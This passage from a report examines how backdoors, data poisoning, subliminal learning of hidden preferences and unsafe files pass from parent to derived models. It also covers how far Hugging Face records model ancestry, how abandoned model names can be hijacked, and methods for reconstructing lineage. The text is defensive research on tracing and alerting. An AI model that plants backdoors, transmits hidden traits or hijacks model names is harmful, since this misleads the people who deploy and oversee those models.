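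Anyone who runs an adapter also has to load the model it was built for. If that model's file is unsafe, the adapter's users are exposed even if the adapter's own file is clean.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering a teacher model's output can fail to keep the teacher's faults out of a student model, as Cloud and colleagues showed in a 2025 experiment. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud's team instructed a teacher to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal. This is called subliminal learning.

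The original finding came with a condition: the trait passes "as long as both share a base model", in the words of *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). A simplified calculation shows why that should matter. Let the base model's weights be θ and the teacher's be θ + δ, where δ is the small change that makes it love owls. On a prompt about numbers, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by roughly Jδ, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Now train a student that starts at θ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. One small step of size η changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and δ is

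δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher's weights, if it moves at all, even though the prompt had nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within one model.

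But a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of number-sequence tests on small models, varying what teacher and student had in common. When both had the same base model, 97% of students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every student in a control group did, and the median gain among that 97% was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base therefore matters greatly when the student has only the teacher's text, but it made no consistent difference when the student could learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word. Labs that distil their own models often have these probabilities, but someone who downloads a synthetic dataset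 usually doesn't.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect is robust enough to worry about. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it appears only with adapters of certain sizes and vanishes under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the best learning rate for each adapter size and found that smaller adapters transfer the trait more strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Adding more unique sequences strengthened the effect. Tang and colleagues also obtained it with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues' results are more convincing, since a poorly chosen learning rate could easily hide the effect. They are also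 unwelcome, because adapters are a popular way to fine-tune models.

Nief and colleagues also found that an inherited trait can depend on the instructions a model is given, which may be more useful for owners to know. They trained a student to prefer wolves while giving it the standard opening instructions of the Qwen models. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with those instructions but in only 12.9% without them, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. An owner who tests under different instructions from those used in training could easily miss such a trait.

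In the example family, M contains none of B's weights, so B's hidden preferences probably had little effect on M unless they left visible traces in S. The risk would be much greater if the university had fine-tuned a copy of B on S with an adapter. Any student model can learn visible mistakes from S, even without a shared base. Nearly all of this work concerns harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours, so it doesn't establish how readily a dangerous behaviour would pass the same way.

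### Wrong labels and leaked test questions

Wrong labels can make a model less accurate, as Zhu and Kang found. But they compared models trained directly on the corrected and uncorrected questions, so their result doesn't show how much of the damage remains after someone fine-tunes one of those models.

The poisoning experiments aren't a good guide to the effects of careless labeling mistakes. Poisoned documents all contain the same pattern, so 250 of them reinforce one another, whereas careless mistakes tend to differ and may be outweighed by the correct labels around them. But a single model that labels a whole dataset could make the same mistake thousands of times, and its errors might then have an effect more like that of poisoned documents.

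A wrong answer in a test set changes the scores of models tested on it but not the models themselves. GSM8K is used for both training and testing, so a wrong answer in it can make a model trained on it slightly worse at maths, or give a model that was only tested on it an inaccurate score. The first model may need repair, while the second only needs a new score.

Test questions that leak into training data have a narrower effect, mainly on B's score. Because F starts from B's weights, it may also have memorized some of the questions, which makes its score on the same test suspect. It is unclear how much of this memorization survives fine-tuning.

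The misleading score can also spread when no weights or data are passed on. The company may have quoted B's result on F's page, and the hospital may have chosen Q because of it. Either can find out how good its model is by running a fresh test.

None of the experiments above tested whether descendants of a model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 can still produce illegal images.

### Affected or possibly affected?

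The table gives a rough judgement for each combination of flaw and route. "Usually" means the flaw survived in most relevant tests, or the operation leaves the flawed part in place. "Unknown" means no evidence above bears directly on the combination.

| Flaw | Training on the flawed data | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Quantization | Merging | Training on the parent's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
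| Backdoor | Usually, given enough examples | Sometimes, often weakened | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Hallucination, jailbreak and prompt injection | Unknown | Sometimes, and may get worse | Usually | Usually at 4 or 8 bits | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Hidden preference | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sometimes with a shared base, otherwise rarely |
| Wrong labels | Sometimes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sometimes |
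| Leaked test questions | Sometimes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unsafe file | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually | Unknown | Unknown | Rarely |

Because many of these entries are "sometimes" or "unknown", it would be wrong to tell owners that their models are affected just because a parent is flawed. Of the 419 children that Nguyen and colleagues found, scans supported calling only 43 unsafe. Owners who check and find nothing may take the next alert less seriously.

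Owners also can't assume that their models are fine. Suppose model Q has a backdoor that works 8% of the time. Even a tester who knows the trigger and tries it ten times has about a 43% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Until someone investigates further, it is accurate to describe Q as "possibly affected".

A warning can reasonably say more firmly that a descendant has the flaw when it contains the flawed part unchanged, as in an exact copy of an unsafe file. In other cases, somebody has to test the descendant itself. For the hospital, that means testing Q under the instructions it uses, because Q could still have the flaw even if F's test result is clean.

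## How much of a model's ancestry do model hubs record?

Before the owner of a possibly affected model can test it, somebody has to find that model and trace it back to the flawed one. The natural place to look is the hub that hosts both. Hugging Face shows a family tree on many model pages, built only from the links that uploaders chose to enter. These links are nearly always right, but a single missing link can hide every model further down the tree.

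### What an uploader can enter

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change. Most repositories include a model card, a text file describing the model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists the fields that uploaders can put at the top of the card for software to read, including four about the model's ancestry.

| Field | What the uploader enters | What visitors get |
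|---|---|---|
| `base_model` | The parent's name, or several names for a merge | The parent on the model's page, and a way to search for the parent's descendants |
| `base_model_relation` | Fine-tune, adapter, quantized or merge | Descendants grouped by type |
| `datasets` | Names of training datasets | Links to those datasets, if the hub hosts them |
| `new_version` | The name of a newer model | A link to the latest version |

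In the example family, the volunteer would enter F's name on Q's card. Hugging Face would then show F as the base model on Q's page and include Q when somebody looks up F's quantized versions. If the volunteer didn't state the type of relation, the hub would infer it. The company would likewise enter B on F's card, and a program could get from B to Q in two steps. Each link is on the child model's card, so the lab that made B depends on other people to record B's descendants.

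All of this is optional. Hugging Face tells developers in its online course that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Its *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the base-model entry as optional, though its *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends filling it in for derived models. Uploaders can type the fields by hand or use a form, and many software libraries fill in some automatically.

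Even a careful uploader can't record a model's full ancestry. The `base_model` field holds a name but no version, so it doesn't show whether the company built F before or after the lab changed B's files. There is also no field for a model that wrote or graded the training data, so the university couldn't properly record M's connection to B.

### A hand check of 378 popular models

Chen and colleagues checked how well the declared links match real ancestry. They sampled 378 models from the most-downloaded tenth of the hub's text-generation models, a pool of 24,686. Two reviewers compared each model's card with the developer's website, code and other documentation to decide whether the model came from another, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

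Of the 378 models, 177 had a declared parent, and 172 of those declarations (97.2%) were correct. Of the 201 with no declared parent, 79 were derived from another model. The cards therefore correctly recorded the ancestry of 172 of the sample's 251 derived models, a coverage of 68.5%.

Someone who follows declared links will rarely warn the wrong owner, but will miss nearly a third of a model's direct descendants. With only 251 derived models in the sample, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The true share missed is probably higher, because developers of popular models have more reason to write good model cards than someone uploading an experiment. Reviewers could also identify undeclared parents only from public documents or their own knowledge, so they could mistake a derived model for an original if its developer said nothing about its origins.

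If coverage were the same across the whole hub, there would be about 240,000 unrecorded derived models in addition to the 540,838 on record. This estimate is rough because the sample excluded image models and unpopular models.

Some omissions look like oversights. Google's gemma-2b-it, for example, is a fine-tuned version of gemma-2b, but its card didn't link to gemma-2b. Developers also often convert a model to another file format so that it runs in different software, but none of the hub's four relation types describes this. One converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B was listed as a fine-tune.

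That mistake would lead someone who trusted the label to underestimate the risk, even though the parent's name is still right. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, whereas a plain conversion should leave it intact.

Records of training data are much worse. Chen and colleagues judged that 371 of the 378 models needed a dataset entry, and 285 of them (76.8%) had none. The 371 probably include many quantized and merged models, which need no new training data, so their datasets could reasonably be listed only on the parent models' pages. Models labelled as fine-tunes are a better test, though the sample is small, and only 11 of 41 listed a dataset. By either count, about three-quarters of the entries are missing. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, searching the hub for models that list it will probably miss most of the models trained on it.

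### Counts across the whole hub

Of the 1,817,398 models in Chen and colleagues' data, 29.8% had a declared parent. About 25,000 more had none but were listed as the parent of another model. The remaining 68.9% had no declared link to any other model. Some of these are originals, and others are descendants whose parents nobody recorded. They matter less than their number suggests, because models with declared links accounted for about 88% of downloads.

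Many of the isolated models have no documentation. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected 1.86 million models at around the same time and found that 67% had a model card. The other 610,000 or so, about half the number that Chen and colleagues found isolated, had no card in which to declare a parent.

Laufer and colleagues also found that a parent model's card is, on average, about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording that shows software wrote at least part of them. Automatic cards could make ancestry easier to trace, because fine-tuning software can record the name of the model it started from without relying on anyone's memory. But this wording appeared only on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters, so people who quantize or merge models seem to have less help from such software.

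Most recorded families are small. Chen and colleagues counted 25,184 families averaging 29 models each, but 80.2% had five or fewer. At the other extreme, 117 families had more than 1,000 models, and the ten largest contained about 31% of all connected models. A flaw in a typical root model (one with no declared parent) would therefore concern a handful of uploaders, while a flaw in one of the most popular roots would concern thousands.

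Some of these families are fragments of larger ones. If the company forgets to enter B on F's card, F looks like a root and Q like a member of F's family. Laufer and colleagues point out a similar problem with models that developers release in several sizes. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B count as separate roots, although they belong to one series. If both had learned from the same flawed data, somebody would have to search for the descendants of each separately.

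In an earlier survey of the 760,460 models on the hub in July 2024, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues found even fewer declared links (*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, 2025).

| Source | Date | Models | Declared a parent | Declared a training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues | July 2024 | 760,460 (whole hub) | 15.4% | 9.9% |
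| Chen and colleagues | June 2025 | 1,817,398 (whole hub) | 29.8% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues, hand check | June 2025 | 378 (popular text generators) | 46.8% | 23.2% of those judged to need one |

The share of models declaring a parent nearly doubled in a year. Uploaders may have become more careful, or more of the new models may have been derived from others. The hub-wide percentages don't distinguish between these explanations, because an original model has no parent to declare and its field should be empty. Only the hand check compares declared parents with actual ones.

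Even popular models can have incomplete ancestry records. Stalnaker and colleagues examined 187 models that were among the 100 most downloaded or the 100 most liked. Eight were quantized, so each must have had a parent, but none had its parent listed in the proper field.

Rahman, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HuggingGraph*, tried to record more of the ancestry by adding datasets and by searching the text of model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Their graph for 30 June 2025 has 68,634 datasets but only 334,020 models, far fewer than the 566,022 connected models in Chen and colleagues' data from five days earlier. An incomplete download may explain the difference. The popular model Mistral-7B-v0.1 has exactly 300 fine-tuned, 300 adapter and 300 merged children in one of their counts, which suggests that their program stopped at a limit. (The same count mislabels Mistral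 as a dataset, so the graph's links between data and models also need care.)

Rahman and colleagues also report that only 2.76% of models "include a model tree", but they were probably counting parents. Their total of 50,156 models is very close to the 49,648 that Chen and colleagues found with at least one declared child. This would explain why the figure is so far below the 29.8% above. As an estimate of the share of models with recorded ancestry, 2.76% is too low by a factor of about ten.

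Like Hugging Face, Kaggle, a data science site that also hosts models, has gaps in its records. Rahman and colleagues ran the same process there and retrieved 105,867 datasets, but they could include only 137 in their graph because most of the others lacked standard documentation or a traceable link to a model.

### Why distant descendants are harder to find

Finding a grandchild requires two recorded links, and finding a great-grandchild requires three. Suppose uploaders record each link with probability 0.685, and whether they record one link has no bearing on the next. The chance that a chain of k links is completely recorded is then

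0.685ᵏ.

| Links in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all are on record | 69% | 47% | 32% | 10% |

A lab that started at B and searched for Q, two links away, would have slightly less than a 50% chance of finding it. The links it did find would be fairly reliable. At 97.2% accuracy per link, a recorded chain of three would have every link correct about 92% of the time.

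A search that begins with a dataset is less likely to succeed. If 23% of models list their training data, the chance of getting from D through B and F to Q is about 11%. That estimate is optimistic, because a model counts towards the 23% if it lists any dataset, and its list may omit the flawed one.

Chen and colleagues report an average chain length of six, but the typical model is probably much closer to its root. They counted every separate path from a root to a final model. A merged model with many parents lies on many paths, so a few merges can dominate the average. Merging was the most common operation in 48.5% of the paths, although only about 2% of derived models are merges. The average therefore doesn't show that a search finds only 10% of typical descendants.

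The assumption of independence may also be wrong, because one person may make several models in a row and document all of them or none. In the most extreme case Stalnaker and colleagues found, a single owner had made 39 of the models in one chain. A family of models whose developers all use a tool that fills in the parent will also have a better record than one whose developers type it by hand.

Such differences make complete chains more common than the table suggests. Suppose half of all families record 95% of their links and the other half record 42%. The average is still 68.5%, but the chance of a complete three-link chain rises from 32% to 47%. Nearly all the complete chains are in the well-documented families, and a search in one of the others usually fails.

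On the other hand, in 82.9% of the chains that Stalnaker and colleagues traced, the owner of the final model had made none of the other models. If people document distant descendants less carefully, as the shrinking model cards suggest, coverage of later links will be below 68.5%. The table is therefore a reasonable first estimate, but the true numbers could be higher or lower.

Uploaders could avoid much of this loss by naming the root as well as the parent. The lab could then find Q from Q's card alone, whatever the company had written on F's. If uploaders filled in the root as reliably as they now fill in the parent, a search would find 68.5% of descendants at any distance, more than twice the share for three links. However, the uploader would have to know the root. If the hub copied it from the parent's card instead, a root missing from that card would also be missing from the cards of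 all later generations.

Many uploaders know which root model theirs descends from, and some already put it in the model's name. According to Stalnaker and colleagues, the licence for Meta's Llama 3 requires the name of any model built on it to begin with "llama3". Of 3,335 models under that licence, only 473 followed the rule exactly, but 2,421 (72.6%) had "llama" somewhere in the name, a share similar to the coverage of the parent field. However, naming the root would not help with a flaw introduced in a later model. If the company had poisoned F and Q's card named only B as the root, the lab or the company would still need the link to F.

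### When a parent disappears

A complete record can also become incomplete later. If the company deletes F, the hub also loses F's card, which recorded that F came from B. Q's card still lists F, but nothing on the hub now connects F with B, so somebody searching for models descended from B will not find Q.

Chen and colleagues compared weekly snapshots of the hub over 17 weeks, from March to July 2025. In an average week, users added 27,311 models and deleted 6,190. Only 127 of the deleted models had children, but those deletions broke 1,440 chains and left 528 descendants untraceable. At that rate, about 27,000 models would lose part of their ancestry in a year, or almost 5% of the connected models on the hub at the time.

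Rahman and colleagues counted about 779 deleted models a day over three weeks that summer, which is roughly consistent. They also counted 233 deleted datasets a day. Deleting a dataset also removes any information on its page about its origins, although the models trained on it may still list its name.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. About seven weeks earlier, when Stalnaker and colleagues collected their data, it was the third most common base model on the site, and 2,438 models declared it as their parent. Unless the owners of those models edited their cards, the cards still named the deleted page. Anyone wanting to warn the owners about the abuse images in LAION-5B could have searched for the old name. But models derived from those 2,438 would have been harder to find if their own parents had also been deleted.

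Old copies of the hub's records can fill some of these gaps. Laufer and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues published their data, so links that existed in mid-2025 may survive there after an owner deletes a model. These copies only cover models that were on the hub at the time of the snapshot. Chen and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face should offer permanent snapshots of a model's full ancestry. Even a stub with the deleted model's name and parents would keep the chain intact without keeping the weights available.

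### When a name leads to the wrong model

Hugging Face gives every model an internal identifier, but Stalnaker and colleagues found that nobody used these identifiers to declare a parent model. Uploaders instead give the parent's name, usually in the form owner/model, and names can change. The team found 596 models whose owner or title had changed. Hugging Face redirected visitors from the old names to the new ones, but the declarations on other people's model cards kept the old names.

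In 16,477 cases the card gave only the parent model's name, such as "roberta-base", and left out its owner. That probably meant the well-known model from Facebook AI, but 39 other models had the same name. Stalnaker and colleagues assumed that uploaders meant the most popular one. This is a sensible rule for research, but warnings based on it could go to the wrong people.

The team also could not match 2,501 declarations of a base model, about 2% of the total, or 34,159 declarations of a dataset. Typing errors, deletions, private models and sources outside the hub could all explain these failures. Another 675 models listed themselves as their own parent, and one model listed the same parent 64 times. In 1,416 cases an uploader had put a model in the field for datasets, either by mistake or because that model had produced the training data.

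A simple check at upload would catch many of these errors. It could reject a model listed as its own parent, require the uploader to specify which "roberta-base" they meant, and flag parent names that match no model. The check could not prove that a plausible parent was the real one.

A model's name can come to refer to someone else's model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, another person can register the account's name and upload a different model under the old title. Programs that fetch the model by name would then receive the replacement.

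The switch is easy to miss if the original owner had first transferred the model to a new account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users have no reason to update their code. But if somebody else registers the old account name and reuses the model's name, the redirect stops and requests go to that person's model without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this by uploading replacement models under abandoned names. Model services run by Google and Microsoft would deploy the replacements, and the researchers found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names open to the same kind of takeover. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment. This protects Google's customers but doesn't correct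 the names on other people's model cards.

For tracing lineage, a reused name is worse than one that no longer leads to any model. Suppose the company deletes its account and a stranger uploads a malicious model under F's old name. Q's card still lists that name, so Q appears to descend from the stranger's model. An alert about the malicious model would wrongly include Q. An investigator looking into a flaw in the original F might download the stranger's file, fail to find the flaw and conclude that Q is safe.

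Recording the parent's exact version would prevent this confusion. Hugging Face repositories use Git, which gives each saved change, or commit, its own identifier. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to fetch a particular commit instead of whatever version a name currently points to. Chen and colleagues want Hugging Face to require a hash for each declared base model. Either a commit identifier or a hash would show that the stranger's F was a different model from the one the volunteer had quantized.

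### When a parent changes

Exact versions matter even if nobody deletes or renames anything, because developers often change a model after releasing it. Over the 17 weeks, Chen and colleagues found substantial changes to 145,445 models, including 13,666 base models, more than a quarter of those with declared children. They identified changes partly by searching developers' notes for words such as "update" and "fix", so some changes were probably minor. But if the lab replaces B's weights to remove a flaw, F's card won't show whether the company started from the old weights or the new ones.

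The lab could instead publish the repaired model separately and enter its name in the `new_version` field on B's card. Hugging Face says this puts a banner on B's page with a link to the new model, or to the latest version if the new model has a successor of its own. Among the ancestry fields, this comes closest to an upstream alert, but visitors learn only that a newer model exists, not that the old one is flawed. The company would see the banner only if it went back to B's page, and the hospital, which uses Q, would have little reason to go there.

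Chen and colleagues found the field on only 1,899 repositories, or 0.1% of the hub. Many of the others may not need it, since most models probably have no successor and a developer who changes the files in place has no new name to enter. Still, users can seldom learn of an update this way. Those who follow the advice to fetch a fixed commit are safer from a malicious replacement, but they will keep running the flawed version after the lab has repaired it, until somebody tells them to move to the new commit.

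## Can missing ancestry be reconstructed?

A model's ancestry can sometimes be reconstructed even when the parent field on its model card is empty. The developer may have named the parent in a paper or a training script, and a fine-tuned model usually still resembles the model it came from. Researchers have built tools that use both kinds of evidence. Documents can reveal links through training data if somebody recorded them. Comparing models can reveal a parent that nobody disclosed, but this mostly works when the child inherited the parent's weights.

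### Reading the documents

Adhikesaven and colleagues traced the ancestry of four language-model releases with ModSleuth, a system they built on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. For a release such as Olmo 3, ModSleuth first gathers the official technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and announcements. It then groups them by topic so that an agent can read everything about one training stage together.

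The agents then list every model and dataset mentioned and work out which names refer to the same thing. Matching the names is harder than finding them because papers often name models loosely. Guessing the exact release too early would create false links, but treating every spelling as a separate model would break the graph into pieces. ModSleuth therefore records each name only as precisely as the source allows (family, size, training stage, exact release) and keeps a vague mention attached to the family until another document narrows it down.

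Next, the agents reread the documents and record the links. Each entry names the upstream and downstream artifacts, describes what the first contributed to the second, and includes the supporting passage. ModSleuth rejects entries without evidence and merges duplicates. When sources conflict, it sends the entry to a separate audit, and people resolve any conflicts that remain.

Finally, the process repeats for every artifact found this way, moving further upstream. For example, the main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a model for research tasks, names OpenAI models as the source of the model's training data, but an appendix mentions examples from a tool called ScholarQA. ScholarQA's code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so Claude is probably an ancestor of DR Tulu too.

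The team had another Claude model check each link against the cited evidence and the web, and it confirmed 1,060 links. The team also gave four general-purpose systems a single prompt. The best of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314 links.

| Release | Links confirmed, ModSleuth | Links confirmed, GPT-5.5 Pro | Longest chain found by ModSleuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 305 | 59 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 613 | 156 | 5 |
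| DR Tulu | 44 | 46 | 2 |
| SmolLM3 | 98 | 53 | 3 |

Most of the gain came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers used long chains of intermediate datasets. On DR Tulu, one prompt did slightly better. The team didn't test how much an expert could find by guiding GPT-5.5 Pro through the search.

A wider count, which adds links found while investigating other releases, includes 1,654 links. Of these, 463 are indirect influences, such as a test that guided the developers' decisions. The other 1,191 are routes by which an upstream artifact could affect a model's weights. They include 813 links between a model and data it trained on, plus the 350 operations on training data and 28 copied weights already mentioned. Someone who followed only the copied weights would miss nearly 98% of these routes.

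Reading only model cards would also miss many links. The full graph includes relatives that aren't ancestors of the four releases, which brings it to 9,112 links. At least 59% of these had no support from any Hugging Face card, and nearly a quarter appeared only in training code.

All these counts are lower bounds, because ModSleuth can't find what developers never published. Nobody knows what share of the true links it found. The researchers tried to trace one model by hand for comparison, but their graph was still incomplete after many hours.

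The automated check removes some false links but can't supply missing ones, because it covers only the links ModSleuth proposed. Claude models both propose and check the links, so they may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way each time. Using another company's model as the checker would help with that, but not with inconclusive evidence. For example, ScholarQA's code calls Claude by default, but that doesn't prove the developers kept the default when they made DR Tulu's data.

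A bigger obstacle to using ModSleuth for alerts is that it starts from a model and looks for ancestors, while a lab with a flawed dataset needs to find the dataset's descendants. Reversing the links is easy once the graph exists. The team could see that Qwen models had directly shaped the training of 167 artifacts, and Llama models 157. But a descendant appears in the graph only if ModSleuth has already read its documents, and hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face don't even have a model card.

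### Asking two models the same questions

If no document names a parent, a tester can compare the models' behaviour. The test in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, requires only sending prompts and reading replies. Suppose the lab suspects that an unlabelled model X is a fine-tuned copy of B. It gives both models thousands of unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and compares the first token (a word or part of one) that each model adds. The lab then has to decide how large μ, the share of prompts on which the models agree, must be to suggest that X descends from B.

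No fixed threshold works. In one of the team's collections, pairs of pretrained models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%. The tester therefore also measures how often X agrees with several control models, which resemble B but can't be X's ancestors. For control number i, call this share μᵢ. The null hypothesis is that X is no closer to B than to that control:

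μ ≤ μᵢ.

A z-test then asks how surprising the observed gap would be if the true shares were equal. With T prompts, and p as the average of the two shares, the usual statistic is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T).

Suppose X agrees with B on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. With 300 prompts, z is about 1.2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, z is about 3.9, and the probability falls to about 0.005%.

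X counts as a descendant only if the tester can reject the null hypothesis for every control. Because each extra comparison raises the chance of a false rejection, the team used the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05.

Nikolić and colleagues tested a method for identifying a model's parent, using two Hugging Face collections with more than 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the method found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct.

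The 0.05 limit covers only errors caused by an unlucky choice of prompts. Two medical models trained on similar textbooks may answer alike even if neither descends from the other, and the test would then wrongly infer descent. Using more prompts made some results worse, probably because the test began to pick up weaker resemblances of this kind. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised coverage from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Poor controls lower precision far more. With four controls chosen at random, it fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other.

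The test also assumes that X's developer isn't trying to defeat it. A newer test, *Stemma* (2026), makes the same assumption. It needs only text from the suspect model, but it requires the source model's next-token probabilities, which a lab looking for copies of its own model would have.

### Comparing weights

Public weights give much clearer evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models are almost uncorrelated, even if the models have the same design and learned from the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from its parent's weights.

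When two models are related, either could have come first, or both could have come from a third. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) reconstructed whole family trees from the models' weights in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*. Their method, MoTHer, first measures the distance between each pair of models, averaged over their layers. A model tends to be closer to its parent than to its grandparent or siblings, so short distances suggest that two models are parent and child.

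For the direction of each link, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. If w is a weight and m the average weight in a layer, the layer's kurtosis is

E[(w − m)⁴] / (E[(w − m)²])²,

where E means the average over the layer. The researchers found that this number rises during broad pretraining and falls during specialised fine-tuning. Of two linked fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent.

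MoTHer scores every possible arrow from one model to another by the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if their kurtosis indicates the opposite direction. An algorithm then finds the set of arrows with the lowest total score in which every model except the root has exactly one parent.

MoTHer correctly identified 94% of the links, including their direction, among 105 fully fine-tuned image classifiers from five families. Its accuracy was 79% on a deeper tree of 121 models. For Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5, it made one mistake, placing 1.4 as a descendant of 1.3 although the two are siblings. An alert about a flaw in 1.3 would then have wrongly included 1.4.

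These tests were easier than reconstructing ancestry on a real hub. The researchers gave MoTHer the number of families and specified whether each model came from pretraining or fine-tuning. They didn't try it on a whole hub, where checking every pair among two million models would take about two trillion comparisons.

It takes less work to compare each model only with a list of well-known base models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that does this by downloading samples of the weights, 100–300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. It takes about two minutes per model, so a hundred computers could sample two million models in about four weeks. The tool's list has 37 base models. It would help the lab find descendants of B if B were on the list, but it wouldn't help the company find copies of F.

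### When weights mislead

MoTHer assigns each model only one parent, but a merged model has at least two. In the example family, MoTHer would have to attach G to either F or M. If it attached G to M, G would no longer appear to descend from B.

Bin Adil and Aamir can recover some merges. If a merged model's sampled weights are y and its parents' are x₀, x₁ and so on, then y is roughly a weighted average of them, and the task is to find the proportions. The parents are usually fine-tuned copies of one base, so their raw weights are nearly identical and many different mixtures fit almost equally well. But the proportions must add up to one, which lets the tool work with the differences instead:

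y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

These differences come mostly from separate fine-tuning runs and point in quite different directions, so the proportions β are easier to determine. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, the user has to supply the candidate parents. When given a model's grandparents but not its parent, the tool spread the proportions over the grandparents, which described the distant ancestry but not how the model was made.

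Comparing weights cannot reveal that one model was distilled from another. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) scores pairs of models, with close relatives near 1 and unrelated models near 0. In tests on small language models, quantized copies scored 0.999, while students distilled from a teacher scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. A better scoring method wouldn't help, because the student inherits no weights from its teacher.

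The query test would usually miss distillation as well, even though a student imitates its teacher's answers. In the same experiments, distillation raised agreement between student and teacher by only 1.4 percentage points, which is about one standard error with 3,000 prompts. Larger students that train for longer may copy more. For the university's model M, a statement in a paper that B generated the training data would be much better evidence than either comparison.

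Heavy retraining weakens the signal of shared ancestry but doesn't necessarily erase it. When Thakur and Khoury compared models with Llama 2, its chat version scored 0.995 and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same shape scored below 0.001.

Changing a model's structure can make its ancestry harder to detect. modelDNA found no match between SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers, and the 32-layer model its developers built it from. Cisco's similar tool, Model Provenance Kit, misjudged four of 111 test pairs, and all four involved drastic shrinking or a rebuilt vocabulary. A "no match" result is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of its suspected parent's flaws.

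Comparing weights can sometimes suggest that two models are connected even when neither inherited weights from the other. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measured the overall size of the weights in each layer and compared how it changes from the first layer to the last. Models of different sizes from one series had similar patterns, and the measure distinguished them from unrelated models better than earlier methods did. This could help when two sizes of a model are separate roots on the hub but may have learned from the same flawed data, though it wouldn't show which data they shared.

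### How many strangers would get a warning?

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when real descendants are rare. Suppose a hub hosts two million models, somewhat fewer than Hugging Face does now, and 2,000 of them descend from B. That would make B very popular; Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 2,438 declared children in 2024. Suppose also that the lab tests every model, with a coverage of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags one unrelated model in a hundred.

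The test would find 0.85 × 2,000 = 1,700 descendants of B. It would also flag 0.01 × 1,998,000 = 19,980 unrelated models. If the lab warned the owner of every flagged model, about 92% of the warnings would go to owners of unrelated models.

| False positive rate | Descendants found | Unrelated models flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,700 | 99,900 | 2% |
| 1% | 1,700 | 19,980 | 8% |
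| 0.1% | 1,700 | 1,998 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 1,700 | 200 | 89% |

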